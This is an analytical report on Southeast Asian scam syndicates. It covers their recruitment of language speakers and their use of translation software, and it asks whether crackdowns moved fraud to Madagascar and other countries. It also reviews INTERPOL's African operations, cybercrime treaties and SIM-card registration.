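Live speech is harder to translate than text. On a phone call, software has to recognise what the other person says, translate it and speak the answer in a believable accent, all within a second or two. Speech systems learn from recordings with transcripts, which are scarce for most African languages, and they have to handle dialects, background noise and speakers who switch languages mid-sentence. The 007TG advert included a request for translation of audio messages, which can wait a few seconds, but no mention of live calls.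 Bank-impersonation fraud depends on live calls, so AI helps a beginner who doesn't speak English or French much less there than in fraud that uses typed messages.

### Why compounds still look for speakers

Syndicates have better software than any beginner, yet they still recruit people for their language skills. Reporting on the UNODC assessment, Koroleva writes that adverts for speakers of nine European languages indicate efforts to recruit in Europe and North America. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a GI-TOC study of scam centres in four regions, describes workforces that include people who can target Slovaks, Hungarians, Koreans, Japanese and Thais. Centres in Ukraine, which mainly work in English and Russian, have also looked for speakers of German, Italian, Czech and Slovak. Recruiters also approach language teachers, and one advert in Russian offered remote work,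 with accommodation "all over Europe", to speakers of any of 12 languages.

Recruiters were already hiring by language before ChatGPT and may simply have continued. The first workers came from China and Chinese-speaking countries, according to Fortune (2025). After China banned cryptocurrency trading in 2021, syndicates needed victims elsewhere. RUSI's *Trafficking into Forced Criminality* explains that this created demand for workers who spoke other languages, that most recruits had to target people from their own countries, and that Filipinos were in demand for their English.

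McPherson reports 80 or more nationalities in the compounds. Translation may have helped to raise that number, so it is not good evidence that the compounds need workers who speak many languages. A Chinese boss used to need workers who understood Chinese, or an interpreter for each group. With software that translates chats into Chinese and a chatbot that translates between staff, the same boss can manage people from almost anywhere. Traffickers can then look for recruits wherever jobs are scarce, and the languages those recruits speak matter less.

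That leaves the adverts that name a language, for which there are several possible reasons.

| What the recruit may be wanted for | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and video calls | Live speech is harder to translate than text | Workers can use face-swapping software for short video calls, and the adverts may be for typing jobs |
| Local knowledge | Returned emigrants in Türkiye know German life as well as the language | A chatbot can supply many facts about a place |
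| Checking the software | 007TG's advert asked for drafts to go to a person first | This needs a few speakers, not hundreds |
| Moving money | Members of a diaspora can receive stolen funds | Somebody with a bank account need not be in the compound |
| Plain labour | The Poipet network advertised "chatter" jobs while using ChatGPT to translate | It does not explain why an advert would ask for Norwegian |
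| A believable lure | A false job in customer service sounds more real if it asks for German | Willing workers also answer such adverts |

Speech and local knowledge are probably the strongest of these for the European languages. Amerhauser and Goodwin stress that returned emigrants know the country they are calling in detail, which makes their story more plausible. Someone who has lived in Cologne knows, for example, how a German bank clerk sounds when slightly annoyed. A model may be able to supply this too, but a worker who has never been to Germany cannot tell when to ask for it, and a phone call leaves no time to ask.

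Many people trafficked to scam centres are educated English speakers, according to AP's *Criminal gangs increasingly lure victims to work in online scam centers* (2026), which reports a warning from the UN's migration agency. Syndicates may want them because English is useful for defrauding the richest large group of victims, as well as for reading scripts, following orders and using software. But educated English speakers are also the people most likely to apply for an office job abroad, so their presence may depend as much on who answers the adverts as on whom the syndicates want.

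Hiring a fluent worker is more profitable than using a compound worker if fluency brings in slightly more than one extra transfer a month. A willing, fluent worker who earns $5,000 a month costs $4,300 more than a compound worker on $700, and the average romance-scam transfer of $4,593 leaves about $4,100 after a launderer takes 10.5 per cent. That average is for romance scams in general, and victims in a smaller or poorer country may pay less. But the comparison explains how a syndicate could use translation software for thousands of first contacts and still hire a Norwegian to close the deal with the few who respond.

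Syndicates' demand for language skills may be weakening relative to other skills. *Cyber Scamming Goes Global*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a UNODC finding that the need for people who could write software was overtaking the need for workers with language skills. It also reports that INTERPOL saw fake job adverts change from "phone operator" to information technology workers and digital sales executives. This is a change in proportions, so syndicates could be hiring more people of both kinds.

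The best measure would be how much more compounds pay for fluent speakers. If a Swedish speaker cost a compound ten times as much as a worker without Swedish in 2022 but only twice as much in 2026, software would be doing much of the speaker's former work. Nobody has published such prices. Until somebody does, it is safer to assume that places with many fluent speakers keep an advantage that cheap internet cannot quickly match. Amerhauser and Goodwin name India, Ukraine, Georgia and the Dominican Republic, where foreign companies set up legal call centres and workers learned English and the manners of the job. A newly connected town has no such workforce. If AI does replace spoken fluency, towns that never had a call centre stand to gain the most, because call-centre cities in India and Georgia would no longer have this advantage over them.

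## Do crackdowns move fraud to new countries?

Syndicates opened 13 fraud sites in Antananarivo, and officials in the United States, China and Madagascar all say they did so because police drove them out of Southeast Asia. The city had little to offer syndicates that wanted to defraud Americans in English, because most of its legal call centres serve French companies.

A raid has moved a fraud only if the people involved left because of the raid and started again elsewhere. Many reports of displacement show only that police raided a site in one country and that a site was later found in another.

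### The main raids, 2023 to 2026

The first big crackdown hit Kokang, a district of northern Myanmar on the Chinese border, where a few families ran compounds that defrauded Chinese victims. In October 2023 an alliance of armed groups attacked the area and promised to wipe out the fraud. Chinese police reported taking about 41,000 suspects into custody by the end of the year. About 53,000 Chinese suspects have been arrested in the wider campaign against cross-border fraud, according to Caixin's *电诈团伙从柬埔寨转向马达加斯加 FBI披露细节* (2026). China later executed key members of two of the families, the Bai and the Ming, according to Humanity Research Consultancy's newsletter *The Scam Compounds Brief* (2026).

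Myanmar's fraud industry now centres on Myawaddy, on the Thai border. Some of the Kokang operators probably went there, but Myawaddy's compounds are older than the Kokang raids, so displacement cannot explain all their growth. Chinese pressure also led syndicates to target different victims, which they can do without moving. In 2021 China's highest court issued an opinion on online fraud run from abroad that mentioned only victims inside China. Syndicates began to switch to foreigners almost at once, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which argues that they learned from selective enforcement that robbing Americans paid more and carried less risk.

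In the Philippines, many fraud sites hid behind offshore gambling firms, which held licences to take bets from people abroad. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr ordered these firms to close by the end of 2024, and a 2025 law made the ban permanent. Andriyanto and colleagues credit the law with a "significant and immediate impact" on scam hubs, but they give no figures, and the Philippine government was one of the 17 that answered their questionnaire. Remarks by US Attorney Jeanine Pirro in 2026 give the claim a little outside support. She named Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos as the region's hot spots and did not name any large compound operating in the Philippines, according to BusinessWorld's *US Department of Justice takes action against scam centers in Southeast Asia*.

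Mehta (2025) reports in *UN warns of massive cyberscams spreading across the world* that a crackdown in Myanmar, which Beijing had pushed for, freed about 7,000 workers from more than 50 countries in early 2025. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that compounds in Myanmar were holding at least 120,000 people captive, and 7,000 is about 6 per cent of that number. Cambodia also carried out raids around the time of the Myanmar crackdown, and the syndicates there moved to more remote places and border areas within the country.

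Myanmar's army raided the KK Park compound in October 2025, and joint operations with China and Thailand demolished it. Some of its workers and phones soon turned up at other compounds nearby, and at least 25 sites in Myanmar appeared or grew over the following months.

The two Chinese managers who moved from a compound in Myanmar to Cambodia now appear to have been fleeing rather than expanding. They left after the authorities seized their compound, Shunda, according to Money Laundering News (2026), a law-firm blog. In 2026 they tried to return to Myanmar. Thai police arrested them for entering Thailand illegally, Newsday reports. If the allegations are true, a raid displaced the pair from Myanmar and Cambodia's own crackdown may have pushed them back, but neither move took fraud to a new country.

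### The Prince Group and the exodus from Cambodia

The largest case against a single organisation concerns the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. In October 2025 the US Department of Justice charged its founder and chairman, Chen Zhi, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors allege that he directed forced-labour compounds across Cambodia that took billions of dollars from victims worldwide. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the group the same day, and US authorities seized about $15 billion in Bitcoin, the largest forfeiture action in American history. The seizure was worth about as much as the $12.5–19 billion a year that Sims cites for all fraud in Cambodia, although part of its value must come from the rise in Bitcoin's price.

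Prosecutors also allege that the group bribed officials in China's police and state security ministries for protection and advance notice of raids. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen, who had ties to senior Cambodian figures, and extradited him to China rather than the United States. His arrest shows that even expensive protection can fail when outside pressure is strong enough.

Cambodia's wider campaign has been harder to judge. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that analysts called the crackdown announced in July 2025 a show for foreign governments. In early 2026 Cambodia became more aggressive and reportedly raided or intervened at 190 suspected sites. According to Humanity Research Consultancy's March newsletter, Cambodia was reporting by that month that more than 210,000 foreigners linked to scam operations had left since mid-2025.

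That number is surprisingly large, equal to 60 per cent of the 350,000 or more people who, by Sims's estimate, work in fraud in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos combined. Either Sims's estimate is too low, or Cambodia counts many people who had little to do with fraud, or some people left and came back. The campaign did hurt the business. Humanity Research Consultancy found operators abandoning sites, leaving wages unpaid and quarrelling with their investors. But it also found thousands of adverts on Telegram and TikTok for deceptive jobs, some aimed at foreign workers already in Cambodia, and reports of compounds that never stopped operating.

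Known arrivals elsewhere are a tiny fraction of these departures. The raids in Madagascar led to 400 to 500 arrests and those in Dubai to about 275. That is fewer than 800 people, or under 0.4 per cent of the 210,000 who left. Police find only some sites, but even a hundred times as many people would be well under half of those who left. Most of the others presumably went home, moved to Myanmar or gave up fraud. Thousands are stranded without passports or money.

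### How closely Madagascar fits

The strongest evidence that a raided operation moved to Madagascar comes from the three Brazilians who told FBI agents about their transfer from Cambodia in May 2026. The FBI's court document attributes the move partly to fighting between Cambodia and Thailand and partly to police action, according to IANS's *Chinese scam networks shift operations from Cambodia to Madagascar amid crackdown* (2026), a summary of AFP's reporting. Other workers told investigators that syndicates were moving centres to Africa.

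Madagascar was holding 160 Chinese suspects in September, and China already wanted some of them for offences before they arrived, according to allAfrica's *Coup de filet contre un vaste réseau d'arnaques en ligne chinois* (2026). They had entered Madagascar under false pretences. This shows that experienced suspects had moved, but being wanted in China does not prove that someone had worked in Cambodia or was escaping a particular raid.

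Chui's team fits the account less well. Madagascar's police found from his passport that he had been to Cambodia and first entered Madagascar in 2024. The Justice Department believes his group set up in Madagascar in early 2025, "likely" after police action in Cambodia. Tsitohaina Ralihivao of Madagascar's communications ministry linked the arrivals to a 2025 crackdown near the Thai border and told AFP, "The same organisations came to Madagascar." But Cambodia announced its best-known campaign in July 2025, the same month heavy border fighting with Thailand began. Both came too late to explain Chui's first visit in 2024 or a site that opened in early 2025, though earlier raids in Cambodia might explain them.

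Chui may also have expanded abroad as a precaution. Benedikt Hofmann of UNODC said in April 2025 that expansion abroad was partly "a hedging against future risks" in case pressure in Southeast Asia grew. The dates in Madagascar fit hedging for the first arrivals and flight from raids for the later ones. Tencent News (2026), in a Chinese summary of the AFP report, dates the moves of several groups from early 2025 to mid-2026. It also describes them hiding in villas at first and later booking entire hotels, which would fit a small branch growing as people fled raids elsewhere.

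China, the United States and Madagascar all benefit from the simpler explanation that raids in Asia pushed fraud to Africa. Chinese and American officials can present new African sites as proof that their pressure in Asia is working, and Madagascar can treat fraud as something foreigners brought. China's police ministry says that raids drove syndicates out of Southeast Asia and that they now tend to move to Africa, the Middle East and Central America, according to Telecompaper's *Chinese police supports Malagasy crackdown on telecom and internet fraud*. The roughly 40 Chinese fraud leaders whom Madagascar sent home or released before the FBI could interview them are the people best placed to confirm or correct this. Fifty Chinese citizens had already gone back after convictions in Madagascar and face two to ten years in prison in China, according to Gulf News' *New US cybercrime unit aids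 crackdown on global crypto fraud rings*.

One widely repeated figure exaggerates the size of the Madagascan operation. Both news summaries link the raids to a seizure of about $52 million in cryptocurrency on a single day. That figure is probably the $52.8 million that US authorities took from wallets linked to the Xinbi market, a seizure they announced on the same day as the raids. Investigators have traced $516,695 to Chui's team.

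### Forty countries before the raids

Foreign fraud sites are much older than the recent crackdowns. In August 2026, Humanity Research Consultancy published a map of Chinese-speaking scam syndicates that documents cases in 45 countries between 2010 and 2026. By 2017, China's government had already claimed cases in at least 40 countries. If the map includes all of those countries, fraud has reached at most five new ones since then. The number could be higher, because the government's list may include countries where the map documents no cases. Still, a newly reported country does not necessarily mean that fraud has spread further.

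The consultancy's second objection to the phrase "expansion of scam compounds" is that most of the overseas cases are outposts. When police close a compound, its tenants can move within weeks, but the landlord's buildings, guards and political connections stay behind, and the tenants can return if the police lose interest. A country that receives a few displaced tenants has gained outposts, and will have a compound only if somebody there builds and protects one.

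Several countries on the map had cases before the pandemic but no publicly reported ones since 2020. The consultancy suggests two explanations. Syndicates may have tried many countries and left those where the police responded firmly, which would mean that crackdowns work locally and that the map mostly shows failed attempts. Or the sites may still be running in countries where few people look for them or publish what they find.

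A country could still have scam sites and go years without a public report of one. If the chance of a site becoming public is 20 per cent each year, the chance of no reports in the six years from 2021 to 2026 is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, the chance of no reports is 0.5⁶, or under 2 per cent. Six years without reports therefore suggest that the syndicates have left if the country has active police and a free press, but are only weak evidence of this if it has neither.

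Cases could also have disappeared from the record because these syndicates changed their victims while still operating from the same places. Before 2020 they mainly robbed Chinese speakers, so Chinese police had a strong reason to pursue them abroad and publicise the arrests. That reason weakened once the syndicates turned to Americans and Europeans. China's strict travel limits, which lasted until early 2023, would also have kept new teams from going abroad.

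Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If the syndicates left, leaders arrested in places like Madagascar should have passports showing that they left the quiet countries soon after raids there. If the syndicates stayed, money traced from victims, job adverts, or phone-location data like that used by the Associated Press in Myanmar should still point to those countries. Chinese court judgments may be the easiest source to use, because the trials of returned workers should establish where each defendant worked.

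Some new sites may have no link to the old syndicates, because people who know how the syndicates' operations work can copy them. In 2023 police or charities freed more than a dozen Nigerians from a centre in Ghana that forced them to defraud Western women, and CSIS could not tell whether Chinese-speaking networks were involved. Humanity Research Consultancy thinks pressure elsewhere has driven networks to Sri Lanka, but it describes fraudsters in Eswatini and India copying the multi-site structure and remote management of Southeast Asian operations (*The Scam Compounds Brief*, third issue, 2026).

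### Workers who restart at home

Raids and deportations have sent many such people home. In China, ordinary workers in online fraud typically get sentences of a few months to a few years, so many of those China arrested in 2023 should already be free. Chinese prosecutors charged about 78,000 people with online fraud in 2024, 54 per cent more than the year before, though that figure includes people who never left China. Over 8,000 Chinese citizens returned from Southeast Asian scam centres in 2025.

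Some of these former workers now run small frauds from Chinese flats and offices, a practice whose Chinese name translates as "foreigner butchering". In July 2024 China's highest court made clear that fraud against people abroad is also a crime. But according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, foreign victims hardly ever complain to Chinese police, so prosecutors have little evidence and low-ranking workers often receive little or no punishment. The Commission knows of at least 40 court cases and thinks they are a small part of the total. In one, police in Jiangxi province arrested four men who were using a flat to defraud Japanese men. The four said proudly that they did not target Chinese people, and many social media users praised them for it.

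In this way, displacing fraud can lead local people to start committing it. The fraud is now run from a new place because a raid brought the skill there. Cheap internet doesn't explain the change, since people in Chinese cities had it long before these workers left.

The same route could matter more in poorer countries. More than 600 Kenyans have petitioned a court for repatriation from compounds where they say traffickers forced them to work. GI-TOC's evidence of repatriated workers going back to scamming comes only from India and China, so the same pattern in Africa is still a forecast, and most trafficking victims probably don't want to return to fraud. But if even one in a hundred of the people who left Cambodia took up fraud again, that would be 2,100 people, more than four times as many as police arrested in Madagascar.

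Outposts can also train people who have never been abroad. In January 2025 Nigerian police raided a site in Abuja where four Chinese nationals had allegedly recruited and trained 101 Nigerians to defraud people in Britain. A month earlier, a raid in Lagos had led to the arrest of 148 Chinese nationals who had allegedly trained hundreds of local staff. The trainees remain after the managers are deported. This training may have only a modest effect in Nigeria, which already had many skilled fraudsters, but it could have a larger one in a town that had none.

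### What the destinations offered

If cheap internet attracted the syndicates, they should have favoured places where it had recently arrived, though visas, protection and buildings could have mattered more. The table shows what is known about five destinations and the Chinese cities where returned workers have started again. The visa column gives the usual tourist rules because many workers enter as tourists, whatever they plan to do.

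| Place | Internet access | Entry for foreign staff | Signs of protection | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | Undersea cable for about 15 years, though most residents are offline | Visa on arrival | 11 Chinese suspects walked out of prison in August 2026 | Villas, then whole hotels |
| Nigeria | Internet cafés from about 2000 | Chinese visitors need a visa | None alleged at the raided sites | Seven-storey building in Lagos |
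| Dubai | Nearly everyone online for over a decade | No visa for Chinese visitors since 2018 | None alleged | At least nine centres, about 30 arrests at each |
| Palau | First undersea cable in 2017 | Visa on arrival for most visitors | Government stopped a casino project, but scam centres survive its raids | Unclear |
| Georgia | Good enough for foreign-run call centres by about 2016 | No visa for Chinese visitors since 2023 | Former security chief arrested over alleged call-centre bribes | Small offices |
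| Chinese cities | Widespread for over a decade | None needed | Police seldom pursue fraud against foreigners | Flats and offices |

Palau, a Pacific state of about 18,000 people, is the only country that clearly counts as newly connected as a whole. Hundreds of foreigners have entered it to work in scam centres, according to a Reuters investigation that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites. A Chinese gangster known as Broken Tooth came to look for casino land in 2019, two years after the internet cable arrived, which fits the view that better access attracts fraud. But a casino also needs tourists and officials willing to lease land, and Palau's government stopped the project when it learned of his criminal record. His visit came well before the crackdowns of 2023 to 2026, so they cannot have caused it.

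In the other five places, a foreign team could have got a good connection many years earlier. Most people in Madagascar, one of the five, are still offline, but this did not deter the syndicates. They took villas in Ivato, a well-off area near the capital, and brought in English speakers recruited through Facebook from Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe. A newly connected Malagasy town would have had cheaper rooms, but fewer hotels and a longer drive from the airport.

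Easy entry is a more common feature. All of the five foreign destinations but Nigeria let Chinese visitors in without a visa or give them one on arrival. This suggests that easy entry matters, but many countries with similar rules have no known fraud sites. Easy visas probably influence which of many suitable countries a syndicate tries first.

The evidence that syndicates move to places where they can buy official protection is mixed. In Madagascar, the escape of 11 suspects caused a scandal that involved the head of the prison service. This suggests that the syndicates could buy help after an arrest, but not that they had paid police to leave the villas alone beforehand. Georgia fits the theory best. GI-TOC reports that an East Asian syndicate recently entered the Georgian resort of Batumi. Georgia arrested its former security chief in December 2025 over alleged bribes from call centres,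 and a court has since sentenced him, The Messenger reported. Dubai fits worst, because the Emirates score well on international corruption rankings and their police worked with American and Chinese authorities on the raids, The Record reports. Dubai's appeal may have been its offices, its airport and its many foreign workers, among whom newcomers do not stand out.

Syndicates appear in the news mainly when police raid them, so a country where corrupt officials successfully protect them from raids would be missing from the table. The full list of destinations therefore probably includes more places with corrupt officials than the known list does.

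Rents are the least documented of these factors. GI-TOC says fraud teams can start quickly in hotels, which need little preparation, and that some expensive homes come with guards. A walled, gated villa with a private guard gives a team of 20 some of the security a compound gives its tenants, without a militia.

### Checking the forecasts

UNODC wrote in April 2025 that a "potentially irreversible spillover" had left criminal groups free to choose where to go and to move when they needed to, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Billion-dollar Asian cyberscam industry spreading globally, UN says*.

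Syndicates will probably keep their ability to move. They know how to open a site abroad, the tools are for sale online, and the Shunda managers allegedly tried three times in two countries. But syndicates had that ability before the raids UNODC had in mind, given China's count of 40 countries by 2017. Much of the spillover has also stayed nearby. UNODC's own summary, published by Prachatai English, describes pressure pushing compounds into other parts of the same region.

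Some countries seem to have got rid of fraud sites after they arrived, so the spread may not be "irreversible" in that sense. Large gambling-linked sites seem to have declined sharply in the Philippines, and some of the countries where reports of sites stopped after 2020 may really have driven the syndicates out. Madagascar closed 13 sites within about two years of Chui's first visit, but it is too early to know whether they will stay closed.

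GI-TOC is more cautious in its April 2026 forecast. It expects pressure on the main hubs to push scam centres into new countries, especially those where corrupt officials will protect them, and expects some centres to split into smaller, networked sites that draw less public attention. The Brazilians' move to Madagascar fits the first part of the forecast, but several of the other foreign sites opened before the heaviest raids. Syndicates were in Palau, Nigeria, Angola, Namibia and Zambia by the end of 2024 or soon after, and the only large crackdowns that could have sent them there by then were the Kokang raids and the Philippine ban.

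The forecast that operators will disperse has clearer support in China, where some work from flats, and in Cambodia, where some moved into villas. In Myanmar, operators instead responded to a large raid by setting up more and bigger compounds. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Antananarivo, where groups that began in villas later filled hotels. Operators seem to disperse where they expect the police to keep coming. Where they feel safe, as they did in Antananarivo until August 2026, they gather in one building again because one manager can then watch more staff.

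## What police and governments in newly connected countries can do

The fraud operators who filled hotels in Antananarivo felt safe until police raided them, so what local police can do affects where fraud is run from. Police in newly connected countries often lose a case long before it reaches court.

### One complaint in three countries

Suppose a nurse in Accra, Ghana, meets a man on Facebook, moves the conversation to WhatsApp and sends $2,000 to his mobile-money account for a fake investment. She complains to the police in Ghana, but Facebook's data is in the United States, and the man, his phone record and his account are in Tanzania.

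She may never complain. In the survey behind INTERPOL's 2026 assessment of Africa, 89 per cent of respondents called underreporting a pervasive problem. If she does go to the police, her case needs a specialist unit, and only 17 per cent of countries have a cybercrime unit with more than 100 staff. Many have fewer than ten. The best evidence is on her own phone, because WhatsApp encrypts messages and cannot read them itself. Copying a chat so that a court will accept it takes forensic software and training, and 94 per cent of agencies said they were short of forensic tools. Few could tell whether the man's photographs were AI-generated, since INTERPOL puts the share of intelligence analysts with advanced AI skills at 8 per cent. (That is probably three of the 36 countries that answered, rather than a share of analysts.)

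The officer next needs to know who opened the Facebook account. INTERPOL reports that police lack clear, lawful channels for requesting data from Meta, TikTok and other platforms. Under US law, an American company may give foreign police an account's basic details, but it usually needs a warrant from an American judge to hand over messages. The platform may have deleted its login records by the time a request reaches the right person.

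The Tanzanian phone company could identify who registered the man's number, but an officer in Accra cannot order it to. African phone companies often refuse to give even their own country's police certain records without a court order, which can take weeks. The officer must therefore send Tanzania a formal request for legal assistance. Such requests stall when nobody knows where to send them, or when the two countries define the crime differently. In the survey, 89 per cent named cross-border cooperation as the most significant barrier to successful investigations, though only half reported significant difficulty with cases that span several jurisdictions, perhaps because some units see few of them. Police can ask each other for help faster through INTERPOL, but a court may not accept the information as evidence.

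Banks often cannot freeze an account without a court order, which INTERPOL says can take weeks or months, and the stolen money keeps moving in the meantime. Two cases in INTERPOL's *574 arrests and USD 3 million recovered in coordinated cybercrime operation* (2025) show that a freeze can be much quicker. In Cameroon, the authorities obtained an emergency bank freeze within hours after two victims reported a fake vehicle-sales platform. In Senegal, the authorities froze the accounts that were to receive $7.9 million from a petroleum company before anyone could withdraw the money. A $2,000 loss is unlikely to get the same attention. The owner of the receiving account may also be a "money mule", someone who passes on stolen money, often after answering a fake job advert.

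INTERPOL says that online scam cases often collapse before trial. Those that reach trial can take years. In 2025, police in Côte d'Ivoire arrested four people over the 2022 sextortion of an American teenager, in what INTERPOL calls one of the first transnational prosecutions of its kind in Africa. The sextortion was linked to the teenager's suicide, so the case was far more urgent than most.

A conviction depends on every step, so improving only one helps less than it seems to. Suppose that five steps (the complaint, the platform's data, the phone record, the foreign request and the trial) each succeed 70 per cent of the time. About 17 per cent of cases (0.7⁵) then end in a conviction. Raising one step to 90 per cent increases this to 22 per cent, while raising all five increases it to 59 per cent. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

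### What the joint operations achieved

INTERPOL tries to speed up such cases by getting police in many countries to work on them at the same time for a month or two. Before an operation, it gives them leads on suspicious websites, internet addresses and servers. Private companies supply some of these leads. Meta was one of them in the latest operation, Serengeti III, according to *Africa cybercrime crackdown nets 1,462 arrests and over $105 million* (Pogorelec, 2026). So police who struggle to get data from Meta in an ordinary case can get its help during an operation.

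The table covers the main African operations of 2025 and 2026. The figures for Red Card 2.0, which targeted investment scams, mobile-money fraud and fake loan apps, come from INTERPOL's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026). Those for Serengeti III come from INTERPOL's *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026).

| Operation | Dates | Arrests | Losses linked to the cases | Recovered | Share recovered |
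|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serengeti 2.0 | June–August 2025 | 1,209 | $485 million | $97.4 million | 20% |
| Contender 3.0 | July–August 2025 | 260 | Not given | $2.8 million | Unknown |
| Sentinel | October–November 2025 | 574 | Over $21 million | About $3 million | 14% |
| Red Card 2.0 | December 2025–January 2026 | 651 | Over $45 million | Over $4.3 million | 10% |
| Serengeti III | June–August 2026 | 1,462 | Over $385 million | Over $105 million | 27% |

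These operations led to more than 4,100 arrests in 15 months, which is a lot for units that often have fewer than ten staff. But the money recovered may not all have gone back to victims. INTERPOL reported that in Serengeti 2.0, Angola seized mining and computer equipment worth more than $37 million and earmarked it for improving the power supply. If the $97.4 million recovered includes that equipment, at most about $60 million, or 12 per cent of the losses, could have been returned to victims.

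INTERPOL's announcements of Serengeti 2.0, Sentinel and Red Card 2.0 report no convictions, and neither does Pogorelec's account of Serengeti III. Some trials may still be under way. Yet INTERPOL advises national units to report how many cases they resolve and how much of their evidence courts admit. Madagascar, where courts had convicted at least 50 Chinese citizens of fraud offences, shows that an African country can provide a conviction count. Police can also arrest far fewer suspects than they identify. Operation Jackal IV, an eight-month campaign in 22 countries against West African crime groups, identified 263 suspects and led to 58 arrests, according to INTERPOL's *58 arrests in global effort to dismantle West African organized crime groups* (2026).

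Nobody has shown that fraud fell after any of these operations. Serengeti III recorded fewer victims and smaller losses than Serengeti 2.0, but one huge Zambian case accounts for most of the earlier totals, and the figures depend on which cases police choose to pursue. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is for illegal cryptocurrency mining in Angola, where police shut 25 mining centres in 2025 and two in 2026. Mining is not fraud, though, and the drop could mean either that the raids worked or that the remaining miners hid better.

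The largest case in Serengeti III suggests that syndicates are still arriving. Ugandan police broke up two fraud rings and arrested 365 foreign nationals, a quarter of the operation's arrests. The rings ran rotating call centres that sold fake investments to pensioners in Asia. The callers were foreigners too and may have been phoning people whose language they spoke, though Radio France Internationale, in allAfrica's *Cybercriminalité* (2026), took the case as a sign that fraud ignores barriers of language and culture.

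Franck Kié, the founder of the Cyber Africa Forum, told the broadcaster that fraud was growing but that police were increasingly tracking down and arresting the criminals, a trend he called "relatively positive". Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a UNICRI publication, is less hopeful and says that the main pattern worldwide is for syndicates to be displaced rather than disrupted. Both could be right, because effective policing in one country can still drive a syndicate over the border. Neighbouring countries therefore have reason to act together, as they do in these operations, but a team can return during the ten months of the year that a two-month campaign doesn't cover.

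### Three treaties and what they let police request

Between operations, police have to rely on treaties. The one that already works is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001 and which countries outside Europe can join. A member can ask another to preserve data immediately, before the other country decides whether to hand it over. Each member must have a contact point available 24 hours a day, and may send another country useful information without a request. INTERPOL counts 13 African countries that have ratified the convention and says that even they use the contact points and unprompted sharing inconsistently.

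The African Union's Malabo Convention dates from 2014 and took effect in June 2023, after 15 countries ratified it. It covers data protection and cybersecurity as well as crime. It commits members to harmonising their laws and encourages them to sign legal assistance agreements, but it is much less useful than the Budapest Convention to an officer with an urgent request.

The third is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which 72 countries signed when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025. It sets standards for collecting and sharing electronic evidence and creates another round-the-clock network, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. The United Nations says it will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. By July 2026, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention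 against Cybercrime*. None of the 22 African countries among the 78 signatories had done so. Indonesia signed in September, according to Lai's *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime* (2026).

After the Hanoi ceremony, the Global Initiative said the 40 ratifications "should not take long". That now looks optimistic, although parliaments often need a year or two, and Russia planned to submit the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026. Even after ratification, some pairs of members will still need a separate extradition agreement, because Viet Nam will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same.

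In the nurse's case, the Budapest Convention can help the officer get Facebook's data but not the Tanzanian phone record, because Ghana and the United States belong to it and Tanzania does not. Ghana and Tanzania have signed the UN Convention, but the United States did not sign in Hanoi and told The Record that it was still reviewing the text. If the UN Convention takes effect without the United States, it could help Ghana reach the suspect but not the platform, so Ghana would need to use both treaties.

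### The risk to critics

Critics fear that the UN Convention will help governments pursue their opponents. It lets countries share electronic evidence about any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes insults to the president with five years in prison could therefore ask another country for a blogger's account details. Domestic cybercrime laws posed a similar danger before the treaty. In 2022 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that the cyberstalking section of Nigeria's 2015 cybercrime law violated freedom of expression, and told the government to change it. Police could also misuse equipment intended for fraud investigations. African police told INTERPOL that they lacked IMSI catchers, devices that identify and locate nearby phones, which could also be used at protests.

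Defenders reply that the final text is much narrower than critics feared. Russia proposed the treaty and wanted it to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but the agreed version covers crimes such as hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. The convention also says that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights, and it lets a country refuse a request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish somebody for their political opinions. Many poorer countries see benefits in the convention because they have few other ways to get evidence from abroad.

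This reply is strongest when a repressive government asks a democracy for help, because the democracy can refuse. It does little for an exile whose data is in another repressive country, since both governments may be happy to cooperate. The narrower text also may not last, because a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) describes this as another opening for Russia's plans to control information. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that governments have not agreed how far outside groups may take part in the members' meetings. One proposal would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, making it hard for campaigners to name a government that abuses the treaty.

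To get the benefits of a cybercrime law without the abuse, a government can limit it to fraud, hacking and extortion, and leave out insults and false news. This would also help its police, because foreign courts are more willing to assist with offences that their own law recognises.

### Does registering SIM cards reduce fraud?

Police could skip some of these requests if every phone number led to a known person. Nigeria has tried to do this by requiring people to link their SIM cards to their national identity numbers. INTERPOL says the policy significantly reduced fraud in 2024, and that hotspots then shifted in 2025 to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where checks on customers' identities have gaps.

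The evidence for both claims is thin. For Nigeria, INTERPOL cites a newspaper article with a headline about the policy erasing 59.7 million phone lines, but many of those lines may have belonged to honest people who had two SIM cards or no identity number. For the shift, it cites a report by Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. Such a company mostly sees attempts to pass its checks with false documents, rather than phone scams. Even if fraud did rise in Cameroon, Cameroonians may have been responsible, and nobody has shown that Nigerian fraudsters moved there.

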